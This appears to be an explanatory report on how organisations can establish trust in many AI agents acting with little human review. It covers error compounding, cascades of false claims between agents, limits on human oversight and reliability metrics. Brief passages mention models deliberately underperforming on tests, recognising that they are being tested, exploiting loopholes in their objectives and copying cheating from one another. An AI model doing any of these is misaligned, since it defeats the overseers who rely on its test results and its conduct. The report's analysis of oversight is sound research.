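# Scaling trust in agentic AI systems: establishing reliability when many agents act with little human review

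## AI agents, trust, and why people cannot review every action

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan a task, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write software, process insurance claims, answer customers and organise schedules. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can pay an invoice, delete a file or send an email, so an error may cause damage before anyone has read the output. A person can watch one agent closely, but an organisation cannot do the same for hundreds of agents, some of which hand work to others. It has to decide which agents to rely on, for which actions and on what evidence. Computer scientists, companies and governments have proposed many mechanisms to help organisations decide, including reliability tests, approval before an action, checks after it, limits on what an agent may do, proof of identity, reputation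 and legal liability.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that repeatedly turns the model's output into an action, such as a search or a payment, and feeds the outcome back to the model. The scaffold is whatever else the builder adds, such as a memory, a connection to a calendar or a tool that operates a web browser.

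Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an overdue invoice. The model's first output is a request to find the invoice, and the harness runs the search and returns the document. The model then compares the bank details with those on file. If they match, it issues a payment instruction and the harness sends it. If they differ, the next step may be a question to the employee, or it may be a payment to the new account, and nobody need have written a rule that settles which. This freedom to choose the next step in light of the last result separates an agent from a fixed sequence of instructions. It also makes the agent's behaviour hard to list in advance. A builder can set the harness to pause for a person's approval at chosen points, and the fewer the pauses, the greater the agent's autonomy. (Words such as "plan" describe a pattern of output here; as Reid and colleagues note, they imply no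 human-like understanding or intent.)

Most steps in the invoice task, such as the search and the comparison, affect only the agent's own workspace. The payment is a consequential action, which is one that changes something outside that workspace. Deletions and messages are other examples. A serious error is a consequential action that causes real harm and that the person or organisation behind the agent did not authorise or would not have wanted.

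Even very capable agents can make such errors. Capability is the ability to succeed under given conditions, while reliability is the ability to do so consistently over repeated trials. Reid and colleagues argue that reliability matters more in many uses. They consider agents strongest in software engineering, where a program can test the output and reveal errors quickly. Agents struggle more in law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the work, and in long-range planning, where there are no known correct answers to check against and an early mistake compounds at every later step.

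A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that exchange messages, share an environment or hand work to one another. Often one of them, called the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A firm can also run many copies of the same agent, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Agents can affect each other without communicating directly, for example by editing the same spreadsheet. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, and the first misreads an account number, the second will pay the wrong account even though it works as designed. Testing the paying agent alone would not expose this problem.

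### Delegation and trust

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. When a principal delegates, it does more than split a job into parts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task, which includes accountability for the outcome. Accountability is difficult to apply to an AI agent, because a firm can give the agent authority to spend money but cannot fine it or deter it with the threat of dismissal. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party answerable for each agent's actions and for the guardrails around it.

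Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of relying on a delegate whose motives differ from one's own. A human delegate may withhold information or pursue private ends. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognised that they were being tested. The more common problem is an objective that the designer specified badly, or a loophole that lets the agent score well without doing what the designer wanted. Obedience is also risky. Organisation theorists use "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. When agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because each request looks acceptable.

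Trust here means a decision to rely on an agent with less checking than one would otherwise do. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what its principal relies on it to do. A principal can decide how much to trust an agent but can only estimate how trustworthy it is. Tomašev and colleagues call matching the two "trust calibration". A firm can miscalibrate by trusting too much, which leads to errors, or too little, which leads to unnecessary review.

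Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a person's instruction and the agent's next stop. Experienced users seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with looser monitoring. That may be sensible, but the figures don't measure how often the agent was wrong, so they can't show whether the added trust is deserved.

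To justify the decision, the evidence should be in proportion to the harm an error could do. Reid and colleagues apply the standard rule of risk management that risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, so the same kind of failure can call for very different controls in two deployments. Tomašev and colleagues also consider features of the task itself, namely whether someone can undo the action and how easily someone can verify the result.

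Suppose a hypothetical agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer who catches every error costs $1 per action. If an error means redoing $5 worth of formatting, the expected loss from an unchecked action is half a cent, so review costs more than it saves. If an error by the same agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the expected loss is $50 per action, and the firm should keep reviewing payments until it has evidence that the error rate is below one in 50,000. A few hundred successful trials might be enough to stop checking the formatting, but the payments would require far more.

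### Three governance tiers

A principal's options for getting such evidence, and for responding when an agent misbehaves, depend on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. In an insurer's internal claims pipeline, for example, the insurer chooses the agents, sets their permissions, reads their records and can stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from. This remains true when an outside vendor runs the underlying model.

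Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace or a standing arrangement between a buyer and its suppliers. Each organisation controls only its own agents and depends on the common framework, or on a party that runs it, for the rest, so trust is mediated. The report compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

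No central authority governs the agents that meet in open environments such as the public internet. A firm may know nothing about the agent it is dealing with, and nobody vouches for that agent. The firm therefore starts from distrust, containing each interaction and verifying what it can. Some common rules may emerge if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards.

A firm's tier depends on how it deploys its agents, regardless of how capable they are, and the firm can misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers may believe it controls the whole system. Once a customer sends their own agent to deal with the service agent, the company controls only one of the two agents in the conversation.

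### The 200-agent example

In a hypothetical example, a firm runs 200 agents under singular governance, the most favourable of the three tiers. Each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, or 10,000 in total. A reviewer needs one minute per action and completes 400 reviews a day, which takes six hours and forty minutes of uninterrupted reading. One action in 1,000 is a serious error.

| Per day | 200 agents | 2,000 agents |
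|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Serious errors | 10 | 100 |
| Reviewers needed to see every action | 25 | 250 |

Twenty-five full-time reviewers are expensive but conceivable. However, the number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the amount of work the agents do. Ten times as many agents need 250 reviewers, and so do the original 200 agents if each becomes ten times as active. A firm that adds agents to do more with the same staff would have to add reviewers at the same rate.

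Managers have faced a similar limit, known as span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues review research finding that this number varies with the field and the goal, and that the best span depends on how an organisation weighs cost against reliability. They ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. Fortune (2026) compared a boss who has 12 subordinates with one who has six, and named coaching and mentorship among the first things to go as the load on human managers grows.

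In the example, one reviewer can check every action of eight agents, but has no time for anything else. A manager of eight people does not have to read every email they send. The manager relies on their training, their track record, the limits of their jobs and their wish to keep them, and spends the day on the cases that need attention. If each agent took 500 actions a day instead of 50, one reviewer could not keep up with even a single agent. Human staff also make their mistakes more or less separately, whereas a flaw in one model can appear in all 200 copies at once.

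Twenty-five reviewers would still miss some of the ten errors. Each would see a serious error about once every two and a half days, after roughly a thousand harmless actions. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" to mean the point at which agents act faster than their overseers can scrutinise them, and warn that it can occur well before any visible failure.

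People could save effort by reviewing only the actions that could do lasting harm. Anthropic used its own model to assess a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), each in isolation, and estimated that just 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample includes many harmless steps, such as reading a file, so the share must be higher among consequential actions. Even if it were 5%, the firm would have 500 irreversible actions a day to review, a little over one person's work. But this saves effort only if something other than a person can sort the actions correctly and deal with the remaining 9,500.

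### How close real use has come

*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" may mean anything from a few dozen agents to thousands.

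How long agents run unattended varies widely between typical and heavy use. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and early January, then fell somewhat. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock and more than one person could watch.

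Johnston and colleagues found that about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied, and they caution that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. The industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted described few systems of deliberately connected agents as of mid-2026. So the 200-agent firm probably resembles the heaviest users more than the average one. But humans are already less involved in harder tasks. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

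If people are to leave most of the 10,000 daily actions unread, they need other grounds for relying on the agents. The firm has to measure how often an agent fails. Someone or something must judge whether a risky action should proceed, and afterwards whether the work is right. The firm also has to limit what the agent may do, which limits the damage an undetected error can cause. When agents from different owners meet, each side also needs to establish who the other agent is, whom it acts for, and who pays if it causes harm.

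## How errors build up over many steps and many agents

An agent can pay an invoice in a handful of steps, but closing a month's accounts may take hundreds, and the agent can make a mistake at each one. Even an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right may fail more often than it succeeds over a long task. When several agents share the work, they can also build on each other's errors.

### Success over many steps

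Suppose each step in a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time if p is 99%, and about 90% of the time if p is 99.9%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
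| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on the average number of errors per task. If a task averages one error, the chance of having none is about 37%, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. An agent that moves on to tasks ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate per step to succeed as often as before.

A check can provide that improvement. Suppose a program examines every step before the next one begins, and catches and repairs 90% of the errors. One step in 100 still goes wrong at first, but only one in 1,000 stays wrong, so the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that the repairs are right and that the check never introduces an error into a correct step. If the check only halts the task when it catches an error, it may prevent harm, but the task still fails.

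In the 200-agent firm, each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, and one in 1,000 of these is a serious error. If the errors are independent, any one agent has a 95% chance of getting through the day without one, so someone watching only that agent would typically see nothing wrong for weeks. But all 10,000 of the firm's daily actions would be free of serious errors on only about one day in 22,000 (0.999 to the power of 10,000).

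Real agents depart from the formula in two ways. First, they can recover from errors, and when they do, pⁿ underestimates the chance of success. For example, an agent whose search returns the wrong invoice may notice the mismatch and search again, losing only a little time.

A mistake can also lead to more mistakes, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of the input for its next step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) includes a manual analysis of failed runs. The agent seemed to have been led astray by its own earlier errors in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These are rough estimates because deciding which steps were correct took some judgement.

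A hypothetical example shows how much dependence between errors matters. Suppose nine runs in ten go smoothly, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, while the tenth goes off course and errs on 9.1% of its steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 81% of 100-step runs finish without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The runs that go off course contain about nine errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly reports that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. The survey treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law. A firm needs results for whole tasks to tell which pattern its agents follow, because the average error rate per step can be the same in both.

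### Dividing the work among agents

If five agents take 20 steps each, the task still has 100 steps, and information can also be lost in the hand-offs between agents. A team has to make up for this by checking its members' work or doing separate parts in parallel.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when it does. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and an architecture (a way of organising the agents). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and planning in the game Minecraft. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same across architectures and matched the amount of computation, so that a team could not do better simply by using more.

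One of the five architectures was a single agent. In the independent architecture, three agents worked without seeing each other's output, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated in rounds, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between the other agents.

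Relative to a single agent, the effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement to a 70.0% decline. On financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 34.9% for single agents to 63.1% for centralised teams, because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, the rate fell from 56.8% for single agents to 17.0% for teams of independent agents. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither job needed a separate agent, and used up its budget on messages. Across all benchmarks and team architectures, the average change was −0.3%.

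The study reports error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times under a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues define this trace-level amplification as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures. They estimate it from the tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) in the trace, the record of what agents wrote and did during a run. These figures do not measure how many more tasks failed, because a team can waste a lot of work on errors and still deliver the right answer.

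| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failed tasks relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The last column is calculated from the average success rates. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this task-level measure. Adding a coordinator roughly eliminated the extra failures of independent teams, but the resulting centralised teams were on average only about as reliable as a single agent and needed almost four times as many turns of reasoning.

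The trace-level measure is open to some doubt. Independent agents score highest on this measure of work caused by coordination failures, which is odd because they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no such failures among them. The paper's explanation is that each agent repeats errors that nobody corrects. In the statistical model, amplification by itself also had no detectable effect on success once other features such as efficiency were included, though it showed some sign of doing more harm where a single agent was already good. The ordering of the architectures is plausible, but the exact multiples are a poor basis for estimating how many serious errors a firm would have.

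The study's statistical model also has modest predictive power, explaining about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). It correctly identified the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases, but when the researchers tested it on three newer AI models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best for all three and was wrong each time. With two of those models, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent, contrary to the study's main result. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Newer models have superseded all of those in the study.

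### Later tests of the team results

Kim and colleagues proposed a practical rule that teams of agents help while a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of tasks, and hurt once it solves more. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, running about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan in advance. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an agent that advised on company policy.

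The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the 45% rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. A cap on tokens explains some of this, since many teams reached it before finishing. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the usual number of tokens.

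Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the design. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools it was asking the database agent to use, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Showing it the definitions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this team of agents than against such teams in general. Still, the team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Such changes can easily be serious errors, and preventing them is a main reason to add a second agent.

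*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Adding agents raised accuracy only when the underlying model was capable enough, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. This seems to conflict with a rule under which the weakest agents gain most, but both could hold if very weak agents cannot cooperate and very strong ones don't need to. In every system, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from one run to the next. A team with a higher average score may therefore still be unreliable on any particular task.

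It is still unclear how far coordination reduces errors, but the evidence suggests that a firm should compare a proposed team of agents with a single agent on the firm's own tasks and at the same cost. It should also count harmful actions separately from unfinished work.

### How one error spreads through a network

Agents in a team read each other's messages, and one false claim may reach all of them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. Suppose one agent reports, wrongly, that a supplier has changed its bank account. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on this claim in round t of the conversation. The probability in the next round is:

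sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers agents that already rely on the claim. In each round, such an agent drops the claim with probability δ, the recovery rate, and keeps relying on it with probability 1 − δ. An agent may drop the claim because of a correction, a check or forgetting.

The second part covers new adoptions. An agent can newly adopt the claim only if it does not yet rely on it, so this part includes the factor 1 − sᵢ(t). The susceptibility, β, is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in one round after reading messages from one other agent that relies on it. For each agent j whose messages agent i can read, 1 − βsⱼ(t) is the chance that j does not pass the claim on. The symbol ∏ means that these chances are multiplied together, which gives the chance that no agent passes the claim on. Subtracting this from one gives the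 chance that at least one does. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads messages from one agent relying on the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. With four such agents, the chance is 84%.

While the error is still rare, the bracket is roughly β times the sum of the other agents' probabilities. Each round then multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. Loosely, ρ is the factor by which the links multiply an influence each round, before accounting for susceptibility and recovery. The error grows if the multiplier exceeds one, which happens when βρ > δ.

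In a fully connected group of n agents, each agent reads the other n − 1. If every agent starts with the same small probability s, the sum over the others is (n − 1)s, so the spectral radius is n − 1. The error therefore grows if the susceptibility β exceeds δ/4 among five agents or δ/49 among 50, where δ is the recovery rate. With a recovery rate of 20% per round, a cascade can start among five agents when susceptibility is above 5%, and among 50 when it is above 0.41%. At a susceptibility of 2%, five agents need a recovery rate of 8% to stop early growth and 50 agents need 98%. If susceptibility is above about 2.04%, even a recovery rate of 100% can't keep the larger group below the threshold.

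The structure of the network matters as much as the number of agents. If the 50 agents exchange messages only with a coordinator, the radius is 7, the square root of 49, and the threshold rises to 2.9%. If the 200-agent firm let all its agents read one shared conversation, the radius would be 199. If it split them into forty separate groups of five, the radius would be 4, and adding more groups of five would not change it.

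This calculation assumes that a link keeps its full strength when an agent gains more readers, which is reasonable for a group chat, where everyone reads every message. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that the result changes if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers. Adding readers then weakens each link in proportion, so the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. For example, an agent that can send only ten messages an hour does not become more infectious under this assumption when it gains more possible recipients.

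They also tested the fixed-strength case with six copies of the model grok-4.3, planting a false answer in one of them. The false answer spread directly to 0.67 other agents on average when each agent had two neighbours, and to 1.67 when each had five. One third of neighbours adopted it in both cases, so the extra spread came entirely from more neighbours being exposed. However, the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbours' sources were, and the model followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. The result is therefore better evidence for the arithmetic than for how agents would treat an ordinary mistake.

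Cutting links also removes a way for agents to compare evidence. In an illustration by Niu and colleagues, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they encounter, the network can have 16 to 24 links per agent and meet this target without crossing the error threshold, given the assumed strength of each link. If they adopt two thirds, no number of links achieves both. The calculation may overstate the benefit of voting, because it assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

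### Evidence for the cascade model

Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each type of network. For a fully connected group, they estimated a susceptibility of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025. Susceptibility times the radius of 4 is 1.48, almost 60 times the recovery rate and far above the threshold. By the last round, about 98% of the agents had adopted the error, and the fitted curve stayed close to the observed one.

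The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose two parameters to match only four points on each curve. They also used a meaningless codeword as the "error" and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the word. Agents might copy a codeword more readily than they would accept a wrong account number.

A one-way chain shows that a system below the threshold can still be unsafe. Each agent reads only the one before it, so nothing circulates and the spectral radius is zero. By the criterion, an error in the chain cannot keep multiplying. But in the same experiment, the final adoption rate in the chain was 92%, because each agent passed the codeword to the next. The threshold does not describe whether an error reaches the end of a short chain. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

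Their other tests used more realistic errors, in six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents. In one test, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer. Standing instructions carry unusual authority, so this test probably overstates how far a casual mistake would spread.

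When the researchers instead put a false claim into an ordinary message, the wording made a large difference. A bare claim rarely affected the final result. Presented as a matter of company policy or the like, it corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and about 30% to 50% in the sixth, CrewAI. The starting point mattered too. In two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% to 16%. So a coordinator can contain its workers' errors, but its own errors spread everywhere. Susceptibility evidently isn't a fixed property of a model, and a firm would have to estimate it separately for different sources and kinds of message. (Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other, such as cheating, which need not involve a false claim at all.)

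### Stopping false claims between agents

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a software layer that sits between the agents and leaves their network unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain. The fastest mode forwards uncertain claims with a warning label, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them.

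| Method | Runs with no corrupted result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fast mode provides most of the benefit. The strict mode adds five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. These figures are averages over three frameworks. Results were weaker in one of them, LangGraph, where the fast mode kept only 58% of runs clean when the false claim was phrased as policy. A competing guardrail that judged whole messages prevented corruption in 79% of runs but left a usable result in only 11%, because it blocked so much legitimate work.

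The layer had to block false claims to be effective. When it only flagged them, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without the layer. Flagging also used nearly five times as many tokens. An agent that receives a warning with a false claim may well use the claim anyway, so a firm cannot count on logging suspicious messages alone to stop an error from spreading.

In the model, the layer works mainly by lowering susceptibility. In a fully connected team built with the framework AutoGen, fitted susceptibility fell from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that ended up with the error fell from 76% to 17% in fast mode and 8% in strict mode. But the fitted recovery rate was zero in both modes, so the team was still above the threshold. The layer slowed the error enough to contain it in a short conversation, though the model implies that the error would continue to spread in a much longer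 one.

For the tests, the researchers also built a knowledge base that the layer could check claims against. A firm has such a record for some facts, such as its suppliers' bank details. For many others, such as whether a customer agreed to a change over the phone, it may have no record, and the layer would have to leave the claim marked as uncertain or ask a person.

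## Measuring how reliable an agent is

The figure of ten serious errors a day in the 200-agent firm assumes an error rate of one action in 1,000. A real firm would have to estimate that rate, usually by running an agent once on each of a set of test tasks and reporting the share it completes. This average makes models easy to compare, but two agents with the same average may need to be treated very differently. Suppose agents A and B each complete 60% of their tasks. Agent A fails on the same tasks every time, so the firm can give those tasks to someone else. Agent B fails on different tasks each time, so the firm can't know in advance which ones to reassign.

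METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes another widely quoted figure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a human, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors cautioned that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how much harm its failures do.

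To measure outcome consistency, they run an agent K times on each of T tasks and let p̂ₜ be the share of successes on task t:

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose agents A and B attempt five tasks five times each. Agent A always succeeds on three and always fails on two, so it scores 1. Agent B succeeds three times out of five on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. (An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation.)

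The consistency score needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. If the average success rate is a, consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at a 60% success rate and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a nearly perfect agent would also be consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

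Each robustness measure is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the tasks into groups of similar confidence and calculated calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches success:

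P = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the share of successes in the group and c_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 45 of them, or 75%. On another 40 tasks it reports 60% confidence and completes 24, or 60%. The gap between confidence and success rate is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second, so calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0), or 0.91.

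An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination. They pair each success with each failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. A firm that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person depends mainly on discrimination.

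The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity ranges from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the most serious. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But the safety score can also hide them, because an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as an agent with the most serious violations in 1%.

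### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The agents attempted each task five times and then again with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and deliberate faults in their tools.

| Measure | τ-bench | GAIA |
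|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability over 24 months | Moderate gains | Barely any gain |
| Outcome consistency | Low | Low |
| Coping with tool faults | Near the maximum | High |
| Coping with rephrased instructions | Little loss for most leading models | Marked drops for several models |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better in recent models | No clear gain; some recent models worse |

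Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry a firm whose agents pay invoices.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The τ-bench airline set has 26 tasks, so a single task moves the score by almost four percentage points. The set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Removing those improved the agents' measured accuracy and especially their calibration, because an agent looks overconfident when its correct work is marked wrong. A firm that writes its own tests should check the answer key before attributing failures to the agent.

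The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have since come out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If these averages held over repeated runs, consistency would have to be at least 0.92 on the mathematics but could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1 on computer use. Accuracy is therefore now high enough to imply high consistency on some kinds of task, but not on others, including the office work that firms most want to delegate.

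### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced τ-bench along with pass^k, a measure that combines accuracy and consistency. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance for one task is pᵏ. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ under the same assumption.

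| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always the same tasks) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B (60% on every task) | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B is the better choice if a program can pick out the successful attempt, as it often can with code. If every attempt takes effect, as with refunds to five customers, agent B will almost certainly get at least one wrong. GPT-4o, a leading model when Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25%.

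To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed and k is 2, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 60%.

Pass^k works well for agents that fail often. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a pass^8 of 99.2%, which a test of ordinary size could not distinguish from 100%.

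### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a serious error. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−fn). This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3. Any failure rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. (It does not follow that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.)

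| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, in the 200-agent firm | Days for one reviewer to check the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 7.5 |
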